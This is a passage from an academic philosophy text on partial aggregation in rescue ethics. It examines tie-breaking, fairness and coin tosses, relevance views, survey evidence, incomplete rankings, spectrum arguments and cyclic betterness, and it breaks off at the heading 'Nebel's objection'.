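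Weyma Lübbe tries to avoid the problem by ranking saving Aaron alone below saving Betty, because it lets Alex die needlessly. Muñoz points out that if 100 people could share the drug, Lübbe would have to rank saving 99 of them below saving Betty, because the hundredth death would be needless. In another of his cases, Aaron, Alex and Alice each need a third of the drug, while Betty and Boris each need half. Saving Aaron alone, saving Aaron and Alex, and saving Betty alone all let someone die needlessly, so needless death no longer distinguishes these options and the intransitivity returns.

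Muñoz concludes that Taurek has to give up transitivity. But this conclusion depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that any two options are comparable, so that if neither is better, each is at least as good as the other. He uses "equally good" broadly enough to include parity. If we reserve "at least as good as" for options that are better or exactly equal, and allow gaps, Taurek's verdicts in these cases are transitive. One option is then at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every person. If one option is at least as good for everyone as a second, and the second is at least as good for everyone as a third, then the first is at least as good for everyone as the third. Muñoz and the defender of gaps agree about which options are better than which, and both avoid cycles.

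Some models of imprecision cannot represent this ranking. In one of them, each option has a range of values, and one option is better than another when its whole range lies above the other's. Saving Aaron and Alex beats saving Aaron, and saving Betty and Boris beats saving Betty, but Taurek ranks nothing on one side against anything on the other. Muñoz points out that ranges cannot reproduce this. If the top of Aaron's range is no higher than the top of Betty's, Aaron's whole range lies below the range for saving Betty and Boris, so saving those two comes out better than saving Aaron. If the top of Betty's range is lower, saving Aaron and Alex likewise comes out better than saving Betty. Rabinowicz's model can represent the ranking with only two permissible rankings, one that places both options on Aaron's side above both on Betty's and one that does the opposite.

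Such preferences make sense if people's lives are not interchangeable, which is how Muñoz interprets Taurek. Someone may want to save Aaron for Aaron's own sake without thinking his life is worth more than Betty's. This is also a reason for a gap in the sore-throat case, because curing Alex need not change anyone's mind about Aaron and Betty.

On Taurek's view, however, adding people to one side never breaks the tie, so saving 100 people is not better than saving one. Muñoz contrasts this with an ordinary choice between coffee and tea, where slightly better coffee may still not beat the tea but much better coffee would. Muñoz sketches a moderate version on which an option also wins if its total benefit is greater by a fixed margin. A defender of partial aggregation needs something like this, along with a rule about relevance, because without that rule enough headaches would exceed the margin.

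*Save the Five* argues that the numbers matter even on Taurek's view when nobody knows who is in which group. Suppose a die has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a large one, and nobody knows the result. A rescue ship can reach only one island. We can treat the decision as six separate choices, one for each person, between saving her only if her number came up and saving her only if it did not. The first option gives her a one in six chance of survival, and the second gives her five in six. If we ought to improve a person's chance whenever doing so affects no one else, we ought to choose the better chance for all six, which means sending the ship to the large island. A follower of Taurek can reply that this does not justify the choice to David, one of the six, once we know he is the one on the small island. The paper argues that anyone who replies this way still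 gives up Taurek's view for rescues of strangers, the cases he designed it for.

### Whether fairness explains the coin toss

In the sore-throat case, the usual judgment is that the rescuer should toss a coin. This supports judgment 3 only if the reason to toss is that saving Aaron and curing Alex is not better than saving Betty. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025), in *How to Count Sore Throats*, offer a different reason to toss. When two people's claims are tied, each also has a fairness claim to an equal chance of rescue. If Alex's sore throat broke the tie, Betty would lose a 50 per cent chance of living, which no number of sore throats outweighs.

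They call two groups of claims tied when neither outweighs the other, which could describe either equality or a gap. But their explanation also works with a complete ranking, as John Broome's *Kamm on fairness* (1998) shows. Broome discusses a choice between saving five people and saving one. He holds that only a coin toss would be fair, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway, because the extra good is large enough to override fairness. If we apply this to the sore throat case, saving Aaron and curing Alex is slightly better than saving Betty, but not by enough to override fairness. Judgment 3 is then false, and the case gives no evidence of a gap.

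Unlike a gap in the ranking, this account explains why the rescuer should toss a coin. If the options were merely unranked, she could save whichever person was nearer.

We can separate the two explanations by supposing that the rescuer must act at once and cannot randomise. Betty can no longer have an even chance, so on the Broome-style fairness account the rescuer should save Aaron and cure Alex. If the ranking has a gap instead, the rescuer may still save Betty. It seems natural that the sore throat should settle the choice when nothing else can, which favours the fairness account, although Taurek would disagree.

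Changing the number of people is less informative. Suppose the rescuer can save only one of a million people, and saving a particular one would also cure a sore throat. Each person's fair chance is now one in a million, so a sore throat might outweigh it. Bourguignon and Mossé think this may be right, but also allow that a fair chance of life may keep significant weight however small it is. In that case, deciding by the sore throat would be worse than in the original case, because it would deprive a million people of such a chance. The fairness explanation is compatible with both answers.

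Fairness does not explain every apparent gap. It has no bearing on the choice between coffee and tea, where only one person's interests are at stake. It also does not explain why a 101st serious injury might fail to settle a choice between one death and 100 serious injuries. On Bourguignon and Mossé's rule, a claim can break a tie between deaths if it is of a *kind* that can balance a 50 per cent chance of life. Paralysis is of that kind, since it can balance death itself. If an extra case of paralysis still seems not to settle the choice, something else must explain this, such as a gap or vagueness.

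### Hart on the relevance views

Hart (2022), in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, asks whether any relevance view can support the coin toss without giving the wrong answer in other cases. He divides these views into two types. Global views, such as ARC, compare each claim with the strongest claim it competes with. Local views first pair off competing claims of similar strength and set them aside, so a weaker claim can count once the stronger ones have cancelled out. Hart assumes no number of lost hands outweighs a death, but thinks 100 lost hands should still break a tie between two deaths.

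| First group | Second group | Hart's intuition | Global views | Local views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One death | One death and a sore throat | Toss a coin | Toss a coin | Save the second |
| One death | One death and 100 lost hands | Save the second | Toss a coin | Save the second |
| One death | 100 lost hands | Save the first | Save the first | Save the first |

Each type of view gets one case wrong. Global views give the hands no weight even when the deaths are balanced, while local views allow a sore throat to break the tie. Some local theorists accept the sore throat result as a minor flaw. Aart van Gils and Patrick Tomlin consider a restriction under which a claim can break a tie only if it is relevant to the claims already matched. This gives the right answer about the sore throat, but it also prevents the hands from breaking the tie.

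Hart's solution uses two thresholds. A claim needs "competing relevance" to balance or outweigh a particular stronger claim, and "anchoring relevance" to break the tie once all stronger claims have cancelled out. In his example, death is at level 1 and paraplegia at level 2, and each level has half the weight of the one above. A claim can balance claims up to two levels above it, and it can break a tie if it is at most four levels below the strongest claim. Lost hands, at level 4, can therefore break a tie between deaths but cannot outweigh a death. A sore throat, at level 100, can do neither.

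Hart suggests a justification close to Bourguignon and Mossé's. A dying person has a claim to be saved and a weaker claim to an equal opportunity to be saved. The claim to be saved disables competing claims about lost hands. Once another person's claim to be saved balances it, only the claim to an equal opportunity remains, which is strong enough to disable a claim about a sore throat but not one about a lost hand.

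Hart shows that a relevance view can accommodate all three intuitions, but his two thresholds create a problem for transitivity. Suppose the rescuer can save Betty, or save Aaron and prevent one level-5 injury, or save Aaron and prevent three level-6 injuries.

- Saving Aaron and preventing the level-5 injury beats saving Betty, because a level-5 injury can break a tie between deaths.
- Saving Aaron and preventing the three level-6 injuries beats saving him and preventing the level-5 injury. Aaron survives either way, and three injuries of half the weight outweigh one.
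- Saving Aaron and preventing the three level-6 injuries does not beat saving Betty, because level-6 injuries are too weak to break the tie.

These verdicts contain no cycle, but transitivity requires the last option to be better than saving Betty. Leaving that pair unranked does not meet this requirement. The fairness explanation can meet it, because it allows saving Aaron and preventing the three injuries to be better than saving Betty even though the rescuer should toss a coin. The ranking of options as better or worse can then be transitive, although the rule about which to choose is not.

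The fairness explanation also restricts local views. In Bourguignon and Mossé's example, one death balances ten severe illnesses, and ten severe illnesses balance 1,000 mild ones. Group A has one person facing death, and group B has 1,001 people facing mild illness, so the rescuer should save A. Now add ten people with severe illness to each group. Some local theorists would match the death in A with the ten severe illnesses in B. The 1,001 mild illnesses in B would then outweigh the ten severe ones in A, so the rescuer should save B. But 1,000 of the mild illnesses only produce a tie, so the one remaining mild illness decides who is saved. If a sore throat should not take away someone's even chance of living, it is hard to see why a single mild illness should be allowed to.

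### What the surveys asked

Kneer and Viehoff tested the tie-breaking judgment in the second of their three experiments, with 109 participants after exclusions. In the story, a cobra has bitten two women, Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and Sally has only one dose of antidote. Ms Jones's husband has a mild headache, which Sally can cure with an aspirin if she goes to save Ms Jones. Participants could say that Sally should save Ms Smith, save Ms Jones and cure the headache, or toss a coin. Just over half (55.2 per cent) chose the coin.

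For other participants, the husband had caught a disease that would cause a mild headache about once a week for the rest of his life unless Sally treated it. Only 21.6 per cent chose the coin toss, and 66.7 per cent wanted Sally to save Ms Jones and treat her husband. The result fits Hart's idea that only some claims can break a tie between deaths, but it puts the threshold much lower than the loss of a hand. Kneer and Viehoff count Hart among the local theorists whose views conflict with the coin toss, but his view is a hybrid designed to support it.

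The experiment does not show whether people see a gap. Participants could not answer that either choice was permissible, and they might have chosen the coin toss because they thought the options were equal, saw a gap between them, or thought fairness required a toss. There was also no version without any headache, so we do not know how many would have chosen the coin anyway. It would help to add that answer and that version, along with one in which Sally has no time to toss a coin.

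The first experiment is more informative about cycles. The 77 participants who remained after exclusions considered a hospital that could afford one new operating room. In each comparison, they said how many patients with a milder condition it would take to justify treating that group instead of ten patients with a worse one, or said that no number would be enough. The table shows the percentage who said that no number would be enough.

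| Worse condition | Constant headaches from a benign growth | Chronic knee damage | Cyst on the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute appendicitis, fatal if untreated | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| Constant headaches from a benign growth | – | 56% | 82% |
| Chronic knee damage | – | – | 86% |

Overall, 58 per cent of participants refused to aggregate in some comparisons but not in others, 39 per cent refused in all of them, and 3 per cent never refused. To have cyclic views about appendicitis, constant headaches and knee damage, a participant would have to judge that enough headaches outweigh appendicitis and enough knee damage outweighs those headaches, but that no amount of knee damage outweighs appendicitis. Since 68 per cent denied that any number of headaches could outweigh appendicitis, at most 32 per cent could have had such views. For any three conditions that include the cyst, the limit is 18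 per cent. Many people who accept partial aggregation may therefore reject one of the judgements that a cycle requires.

In the third experiment, 65.9 per cent of 138 participants said that no number of severed fingers outweighs a life. This supports the weakest step in Voorhoeve's severed-fingers example. But the experiment did not test whether people think enough severed fingers outweigh paraplegia, so it does not show how many would accept the whole cycle.

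## Replacing the cycle with an incomplete ranking

In the three-group case, where B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, leaving only one pair unranked does not produce a transitive ranking. The same is true of cycles of any length.

Suppose X₂ beats X₁, X₃ beats X₂, and so on up to Xₙ, while X₁ beats Xₙ. A defender of partial aggregation withdraws the verdict that X₁ beats Xₙ, meaning to leave that pair unranked, and keeps the rest. But the remaining verdicts still rank the pair by transitivity. X₃ beats X₂ and X₂ beats X₁, so X₃ beats X₁. X₄ beats X₃, so it beats X₁ too, and so on up to Xₙ. Xₙ therefore beats X₁, which is the opposite of the verdict she withdrew. The numbering can start anywhere in the loop, so the same thing happens whichever verdict she picks, and she must withdraw at least two to leave any of these pairs unranked.

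Withdrawing two verdicts is also enough, because it cuts the loop into two chains. If she keeps the order within each chain and leaves the two chains unranked against each other, the result is transitive. In the three-group case, someone who keeps A over C, so that one death still outweighs a million headaches, must withdraw both other verdicts. A and C then form one chain, and B is unranked against either.

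She could instead settle for a ranking that is acyclic but not transitive, keeping B above A and A above C while leaving B and C unranked. B is then the only maximal option. But she has to explain why B doesn't rank above C when it ranks above A and A ranks above C. Without an explanation, she should accept that 100 serious injuries outweigh a million headaches. That gives the complete ranking B, A, C, but Mann's recipe then produces a new cycle further down the scale by inserting a harm between serious injuries and headaches.

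### Two admissible orderings

So far the gaps are just deleted verdicts, but a simple model explains where they come from. A complete, transitive ranking without ties can agree with at most two of ARC's three verdicts. Only two such rankings place A over C and keep one other verdict, and their lexical cut-offs are in different places.

- The *high-line* ordering puts the cut-off just above serious injury. One death outweighs any number of serious injuries or headaches, but injuries and headaches trade off against each other. The order is A, C, B.
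- The *low-line* ordering puts the cut-off just below serious injury. Deaths and serious injuries trade off against each other, and either outweighs any number of headaches. The order is B, A, C.

Suppose both orderings are admissible, and one option is better than another only if both orderings rank it higher. With Mann's strengths of 100, 10 and 0.1, the comparisons are as follows.

| Choice | High line | Low line | Result |
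|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, because no number of injuries outweighs a death | B, by 1,000 to 100 | Gap |
| B or C | C, by 100,000 to 1,000 | B, because no number of headaches outweighs an injury | Gap |
| A or C | A | A | A is better |

As in Rabinowicz's model, the resulting ranking is transitive because each ordering is. The gaps are also insensitive to sweetening. Adding a thousand people to B leaves it unranked against A, since the high-line ordering still puts the death first. When all three options are available, A and B are maximal and C is not, whereas ARC leaves no maximal option.

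The model as it stands has a serious defect, because it implies that no number of serious injuries outweighs a death. The judgment that enough of them do is one of the two that motivated partial aggregation, and the defender has given it up to keep the other.

### A fourth harm

The defect arises because serious injury is the only harm on the scale between death and a headache. It is therefore both the harm that, in large numbers, should outweigh death and the harm whose place relative to the cut-off is unsettled. A longer scale can use a different harm for each role. The following example has four groups, with invented strengths.

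| Group | Strength of each claim | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 paralyses | 50 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 lost fingers | 5 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 headaches | 0.1 | 100,000,000 |

If claims one fiftieth as strong as their strongest competitor are relevant, ARC produces a cycle. The paralyses beat the death, the fingers beat the paralyses, the headaches beat the fingers, and the death beats the headaches.

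In this example, the high line is just above a lost finger and the low line is just below it. On the high-line ordering, deaths and paralyses come before everything else, so the order is paralyses, death, headaches, fingers. On the low-line ordering, only headaches fall below the cut-off, so the order is fingers, paralyses, death, headaches.

Both orderings place the paralyses above the death and the death above the headaches, so the defender keeps both motivating judgments. The fingers come last in one ordering and first in the other, so they are unranked against all three other groups. The defender has withdrawn only the two verdicts in the loop that compare the fingers with their neighbours.

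She may want to keep more. Most participants in Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment thought that no number of severed fingers outweighs a life. But if 1,000 paralyses outweigh one death, and one death outweighs any number of fingers, then 1,000 paralyses outweigh any number of fingers. The cut-off would then lie exactly between paralysis and the loss of a finger.

The same reasoning applies to any finite scale. Suppose that for every kind of harm, either enough cases of it outweigh a death or a death outweighs any number of cases. Somewhere on the scale, a harm that can outweigh a death must be next to one that cannot. By transitivity, a large enough group with the greater harm then outweighs any number of people with the slightly lesser one. To avoid this result, the defender needs at least one kind of harm in the middle for which large numbers of cases are unranked against a death.

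### Why a range of exchange rates is not enough

A simpler model would drop the cut-offs and use only a range of exchange rates, as in the earlier model of deaths and serious injuries. This works for moderately serious harms but not for headaches. Suppose one death is as bad as anywhere from a million to ten billion headaches. Preventing ten billion and one headaches is then better than saving the life, because it is better at every rate in the range. Raising the upper limit only increases the number of headaches required.

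Spreading the imprecision over many small steps does not help either. If ten steps lead from death to headaches and no step has a rate above 100 to one, the combined rate cannot exceed 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. Any larger number of headaches therefore outweighs a death on every admissible ordering.

The range could instead have no upper limit, so that for any number of headaches, some admissible rate is higher. Then no number of headaches is better to prevent than a death. But each rate is finite, so for any large number of headaches there are also admissible rates at which preventing the headaches is better. This leaves a gap in the ranking, so the rescuer may either save the life or prevent the headaches. Partial aggregation was supposed to require her to save the life. She is required to do so only if every admissible ordering places one death above any number of headaches. Every ordering must then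 contain a cut-off, and the orderings can differ only in where it falls.

### The spectrum argument and radical incommensurability

In debates about the value of outcomes, the chain from death to headaches is an example of a *spectrum argument*. Larry Temkin's favourite version concerns pain within one very long life. Imagine a life with two years of excruciating torture, a second life with four years of slightly less intense torture, a third with eight years of something slightly milder still, and so on. All the lives include 15 mosquito bites a month, and the last one adds only a sixteenth bite each month for an enormous length of time. Henrik Andersson, in his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, sets out the four claims that Temkin finds plausible:

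1. A pain is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts at least twice as long.
2. A finite series of such small reductions leads from torture to a mosquito bite.
3. Two years of torture is worse than the discomfort of a mosquito bite, however long that discomfort lasts.
4. "Better than" is transitive.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that the life with torture is better than the life with the extra bites, but claim 3 implies that it is worse. Temkin rejects claim 4. Mann's chain has the same structure, but it increases the number of people instead of the amount of time.

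An incomplete ranking blocks the argument by making claim 1 false for at least one step, without ranking the longer, milder pain as better. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that this reply works formally but argue that it has a hidden drawback. An ordinary gap in the ranking is not enough, because it may close as the numbers grow. Suppose 1,000 paralyses were unranked against 100,000 lost fingers, but two million lost fingers were clearly worse than the paralyses. Someone could then rebuild the chain by using two million lost fingers and increasing the number of headaches to match.

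The gap in the ranking must therefore remain however large the numbers become. Suppose that any group on the scale could be outweighed by a large enough group with the next milder harm. Then we could start from one death and, in a finite number of steps, reach a group of headaches that outweighed it. If no number of headaches can outweigh a death, then somewhere on the scale there is a group that no number of people with the next milder harm can outweigh. Either that group outweighs any number of them, which is the abrupt drop between neighbours that the defender hoped to avoid, or, once the milder group is large enough, the two are unranked however many more people are added to it.

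Handfield and Rabinowicz call this second possibility radical. In the definition Andersson and Herlitz quote, radical indeterminacy requires a threshold quantity of one kind of harm. For every quantity at or above the threshold, it is indeterminate whether that quantity is worse than any sufficiently large quantity of the other kind. Radical incommensurability is defined the same way, except that the quantities are incommensurable rather than indeterminately ranked.

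The four-group ranking contains gaps of this kind. Both orderings rank preventing 1,000 paralyses above preventing 9,999 lost fingers. At 10,001 fingers, only the low-line ordering reverses, and the two still differ at a trillion fingers. The same kind of gap exists between lost fingers and headaches.

Most familiar gaps close when one option improves enough. Two careers may be on a par, but a large enough pay rise makes one of them better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chang finds persistent parity generally implausible for this reason, though she thinks it might be plausible in a spectrum. Herlitz (2020) argues in *Spectrum arguments, parity and persistency* that parity blocks spectrum arguments only on a specific account of how it persists.

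Rabinowicz gives a more constructive answer in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*. He agrees that persistent gaps are highly atypical, but he thinks they make sense if parity means that opposite preferences are both permissible. In the four-group ranking, if it is permissible to give paralysis absolute priority over lost fingers, then no number of lost fingers can make that preference impermissible. The careers differ because no sensible ranking of them ignores salary. Radical incommensurability is therefore about as plausible as the claim that a reasonable person may either draw a lexical line at that point on the scale or decline to.

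### Vagueness about where the line falls

Andersson thinks one can answer Temkin without gaps. Excruciating torture and a mosquito bite differ in kind as well as in intensity, so a difference in kind must arise somewhere along the spectrum. At that point, extra time does not make up for lower intensity, and claim 1 fails. It may be indeterminate where this happens, as in the paradox of the heap.

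Temkin replies that neighbouring pains are so similar that claim 1 must apply to them, even if they differ in kind. Andersson thinks this reply just repeats claim 1. He also cites a result by Gustaf Arrhenius and Rabinowicz about weak inferiority. One harm is *weakly inferior* to another if some number of cases of the first is worse than any number of cases of the second. The result is that, in a complete and transitive ranking, if the first harm in a finite series is weakly inferior to the last, then some harm in the series is weakly inferior to the next one. The proof is the chain argument of the last few paragraphs, with completeness ruling out the persistent gap.

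This result alone does not contradict claim 1, because one case of a harm can be better than one case of the next even if many cases of it are worse than any number of cases of the next. Andersson therefore also assumes proportionality. If ten years of an intense headache are better than 20 years of a slightly milder one, then 20 years of the intense headache are better than 40 years of the milder one. He grants that this might fail for very short pains, but thinks anyone who accepts claim 1 will find it hard to reject for the pains in Temkin's spectrum.

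Andersson also accepts that the indeterminacy has to be radical. Handfield and Rabinowicz suspect that a large enough difference in quantity must eventually overwhelm indeterminacy about quality, but they admit they have no robust intuitions about this. Andersson concludes that radical indeterminacy is easier to accept than intransitivity. That comparison gives no independent reason to think that the indeterminacy exists.

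Dale Dorsey has proposed that the difference in kind concerns a person's major life projects. On his view, a harm that interferes with such a project is worse than any number of harms that do not. Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, replies with the case of Bob, whose project is to play the trombone. Trombone noise gives him such terrible headaches that he has to take up the flute, his second choice. A million other people could have disastrous migraines for a month without giving up any of their projects. It seems much worse to let the million suffer. Vagueness does not help Dorsey, because it is clear which harms interfere with a project and which do not. The objection works against Dorsey's way of drawing the line, but not against every way of drawing it. Vagueness can excuse uncertainty about cases close to a boundary, but a view must still give the right verdict about clear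 cases on each side.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, gives an example in which vagueness is plainly the right diagnosis. Say that one pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. It seems that for any pleasure, a slightly less intense one could outdo it by lasting long enough. Since the relation is transitive, it follows that a barely noticeable pleasure could outdo an ecstatic one, which is absurd. The steps work only if a slight drop in intensity never turns an ecstatic pleasure into one that is not ecstatic. Once it does, the new pleasure is ecstatic for no time at all, however long it lasts. The argument is therefore the paradox of the heap applied to the word "ecstatic".

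The example answers a general objection to explaining spectrum arguments by vagueness. Derek Parfit and Stuart Rachels pointed out that each step in a paradox of the heap is supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in a spectrum argument is supposed to make things better. But each step in Thomas's example is also supposed to be an improvement, so this difference cannot show that vagueness is irrelevant. It does not follow that "better" works like "outdoes", and Thomas leaves open whether vagueness is the best diagnosis of every spectrum argument.

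Thomas also argues that parity alone doesn't explain why nearly everyone thinks the second of two neighbouring options is better than the first. He proposes that each such claim is *nearly* true, meaning that it holds on almost all sharpenings of "better". Parity and vagueness can be combined, so that two options are on a par even though it is nearly true that one of them is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz's "almost better" is meant to explain the same judgement without vagueness.

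With only two orderings, the cut-off model explains little of each step's appeal. The step from paralyses to fingers holds on one ordering and fails on the other, so it should seem no better than a toss-up. Adding more harms and more possible cut-offs improves the explanation but leaves more comparisons without a verdict. With 50 admissible cut-offs between successive harms on a finer scale, each doubtful step fails on one ordering and holds on the other 49. But large numbers of any of the 49 kinds of harm between the highest and lowest cut-offs are then unranked against death.

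### Broome's alternative: a sequence that never gets there

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that neither incommensurability nor vagueness is the main reason such arguments fail. In Parfit's series of ever larger populations with ever lower well-being, he says, even if adding people can always make up for some reduction in well-being, the reductions may have to get smaller and smaller. The series can then go on for ever without reaching lives barely worth living, just as 1, ¾, ⅝, and so on never gets down to ½.

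As an invented example for rescues, suppose that preventing n harms of strength s has a value of s × n/(n + 1). Preventing one death, at strength 100, is worth 100 × ½ = 50. Preventing six harms of strength 60 is worth about 51.4, which outweighs the death. Fifteen harms of strength 55 are worth slightly more than those six, and 118 harms of strength 52 slightly more than those fifteen. But n/(n + 1) is always below one, so no number of harms of strength 50 or less can outweigh the original death, and the chain cannot reach a headache of strength 0.1.

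This ranking is complete and precise, and it has no single cut-off, since the limit is 50 for one death but about 67 for two. So a defender of partial aggregation can, in principle, keep both motivating judgments without any gaps. But the ranking also implies that 118 harms of strength 52 outweigh any number of harms of strength 51.5, which is hard to believe. A different formula would only move the problem because, as Broome accepts, any finite series that leads all the way down must contain a step that no increase in numbers can make up for.

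Broome thinks this should cause no discomfort. In his view, people confuse two claims that differ only in the order of their parts. The first is that for any population, there is some reduction in well-being small enough that extra people can make up for it. The second is that there is some fixed reduction that extra people can make up for in every population. Only the second claim leads to the bottom of the scale, and he doubts that intuition can tell the two apart.

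This diagnosis is less convincing for a list of particular harms. Schönherr accepts Broome's mathematical point but sets out a finite chain of harms from death to a barely noticeable one-minute headache. Part of the chain goes from serious migraines seven days a week to six days, then five. It seems that ten people with migraines on six days are worse off, taken together, than one person with migraines on seven. Someone who judges this hasn't confused two claims about arbitrarily small reductions, because the list fixes the size of each step in advance.

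Broome is right, however, about what blocks the inference. In the four-group ranking, the chain stops because no number of lost fingers outweighs 1,000 paralyses, and it would stop there whether the two were unranked or the paralyses were worse. The gap in the ranking instead lets the defender deny that the lost fingers are worse without having to say that the paralyses are worse than any number of lost fingers.

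The gap also leaves a sharp boundary. Enough paralyses outweigh a death, but no number of lost fingers does. If the harms between these were ranked finely by severity, there would be a least severe harm that can outweigh a death, and the next harm down would be merely unranked against it. A change from "better" to "unranked" is less drastic than one from "better" to "worse", but the boundary is still exact. The defender could remove it by saying that it is vague which orderings are admissible, as Thomas does for sharpenings, but she would then need vagueness as well as gaps.

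### Whether to give up completeness or transitivity

Temkin argues that transitivity fails because value is "essentially comparative", meaning that which considerations matter in assessing an outcome depends on what it is compared with. ARC has the same feature, since headaches count against serious injuries but not against death. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that one can accept this feature without accepting cycles.

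He makes the point with two invented relations. One person is *more ertnog* than another if she is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than that and she weighs more. Suppose Ann is 70 inches tall and weighs 200 pounds, Beth is 71 inches and 180 pounds, and Cath is 72 inches and 160 pounds. Ann is more ertnog than Beth, and Beth is more ertnog than Cath, because in each pair the heights are close and the first woman is heavier. But Cath is more ertnog than Ann, because she is two inches taller. As with ARC, there is a cycle because weight matters only in close comparisons.

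One person is *more fleepish* than another if she is at least two inches taller. If neither is, they are unranked. Cath is more fleepish than Ann, and Beth is unranked against both. This ranking is transitive. Nobody has a degree of fleepishness of her own, so the relation is comparative in the weaker of the two senses that Handfield finds in Temkin. The incomplete ranking of the three groups has the same structure, with A above C and B unranked against both.

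Handfield then argues that anyone who denies that each outcome has a fixed degree of goodness must accept either that some outcomes are incommensurable or that "better than" is not transitive. Otherwise the ranking would be complete and transitive, so one could give each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and these numbers would behave just like fixed degrees of goodness. He does not regard this argument as decisive.

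He gives several reasons for preferring incommensurability to intransitivity. Many philosophers already accept incommensurability, whereas few accept intransitivity. Incomplete and cyclic preferences can both expose an agent to exploitation. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect herself by adding a rule for unranked options, such as keeping what she has, but an agent with cyclic preferences would probably have to choose against her preferences to protect herself. If value depends on human responses, as some metaethical theories hold, limits on what people can compare would leave some pairs unranked. Finally, others have independently interpreted Temkin's spectrum cases as cases of incommensurability or indeterminacy.

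These reasons are strongest for claims about which outcomes are better. They are weaker against someone who, like Voorhoeve, makes claims only about whom one ought to save, because that person can use Tomlin's defence of intransitivity. Handfield considers the related possibility that betterness depends on the whole set of available alternatives. He would then require transitivity only within a fixed set. This would not license the inferences from one set to another that Temkin wants, but it would still guarantee that some option in a finite set is no worse than any other, which is enough to guide a rescuer who has all three groups in front of her.

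### Requirements that become permissions

The main drawback of an incomplete ranking is that it permits choices that partial aggregation forbids. Under the usual rule, a rescuer may choose either of two unranked options. In the original three-group model, she may therefore save one person from death and leave 100 people, or a billion, to suffer serious injuries. That is close to the anti-aggregationist position that partial aggregation was meant to replace.

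The four-group ranking avoids that result but has a problem of its own. If she can prevent either 1,000 paralyses or some number of lost fingers, she must prevent the paralyses as long as fewer than 10,000 fingers are at stake. From 10,001 upwards she may do either, however large the number gets. Someone who thinks that fingers matter will object that a large enough number, such as a trillion, must make it obligatory to save the fingers. But if enough fingers did outweigh the paralyses, transitivity would make them outweigh the death too, and the defender would need to find gaps in the ranking further down the scale.

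How much this matters depends on whether people held the verdicts that the incomplete ranking drops. Kneer and Viehoff's first experiment suggests that many did not, since most participants said that no number of constant headaches outweighs appendicitis. Such people would object to the ranking for the opposite reason, because permitting us to help the larger group concedes something to aggregation. Those who also think that no number of severed fingers outweighs a life want the ranking to require saving the life, but it only permits this.

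The defender can reduce this problem by choosing a narrow range of admissible cut-offs, so that few kinds of harm are unranked against death. But a narrow range is close to a sharp line, and it makes the appeal of the steps harder to explain. A wide range eases both difficulties but leaves more kinds of harm unranked against death. If the defender treats the orderings as ways of making a vague word precise, she need not say that the rescuer is permitted to choose either way. What the rescuer ought to do is then unsettled, which avoids the objectionable permission but gives the rescuer less guidance.

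The replacement also weakens the rationale. On ARC, a death deprives a headache of all force. In both lexical orderings, a headache always has some force, though never enough to outweigh a death, so it can break a tie between two deaths. Both orderings therefore rank saving Aaron and curing Alex's sore throat above saving Betty. The defender can still recommend a coin toss on grounds of fairness, as Bourguignon and Mossé do, but she can no longer say that the sore throat is irrelevant.

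## Keeping the cycle and choosing among three or more groups

An incomplete ranking avoids the cycle by withdrawing some of the verdicts that form it. Someone who finds all the verdicts convincing may prefer to keep them and accept that B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. She then has to explain how this cycle could be correct, and she needs a rule for choosing when all three groups need help at once.

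### Cycles in "better than"

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, the best-known defenders of such cycles, think that the relation "better than" can itself be cyclic. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) describes an example of Rachels's that works like Temkin's series from torture to mosquito bites. In both, each pain is slightly milder than the one before it but lasts longer and seems worse, yet the last pain seems better than the first.

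For rescues, Temkin relies on two principles he calls Standard Views. The first is that a smaller benefit to many people is generally better than a larger benefit to a few, if enough people get the smaller benefit and the two benefits are not too different in size. The second is that a large enough benefit to a few people is better than a small enough benefit to virtually any number. These are general versions of the two judgments behind partial aggregation.

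*Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve 2013) objects that phrases like "virtually any number" are too vague to produce a cycle. To produce one, Temkin needs the simpler claim that curing one young person of a terminal illness is better than curing any number of headaches. Voorhoeve also cites psychological research suggesting that people undervalue saving large numbers from harm. This makes the headache judgment less reliable, but the same problem affects every form of partial aggregation, with or without cycles.

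Temkin thinks transitivity seems obvious because people imagine that each outcome has a score based on its own features. If the scores are fixed and a higher score is better, there can be no loop. He rejects this picture because he thinks value is essentially comparative. Muñoz argues in *Sources of Transitivity* that a loop can arise even when every score is fixed, if scores have several parts and we do not simply add them. In his example, three people must all have the same snack, and the numbers measure how good each snack would be for each person.

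| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose one snack is better than another if it is better for most people. Apples then beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples, although none of the numbers changes. The column totals are 11, 7 and 3, so ranking the snacks by total would produce no loop. Muñoz uses majority rule only to show that fixed values do not guarantee transitivity. He does not recommend it for values, because it ignores how much each person gains.

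His more plausible rule for comparing populations looks at average well-being first, and at total well-being only when the averages are close. The three-group case fits the same pattern. We can describe each group by the strength of one claim and the total strength of all its claims, which gives 100 and 100 for A, 10 and 1,000 for B, and 0.1 and 100,000 for C. If one group's claims are more than 100 times as strong as the other's, that group wins. Otherwise the group with the larger total wins. These rules reproduce ARC's verdicts, and each group keeps the same two numbers in every comparison.

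Muñoz calls this effect "screening off". The large total in C still makes C good in one respect, but it has no influence when the other group's claims are so much stronger. He also points out that the cycle needs only three members, not a long series of tiny steps. Vagueness about where the threshold falls therefore does not remove it. The model shows that a cyclic ranking can be coherent even when no values change from one comparison to the next, but it gives no reason to think that this way of combining strength and number is right.

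### Nebel's objection

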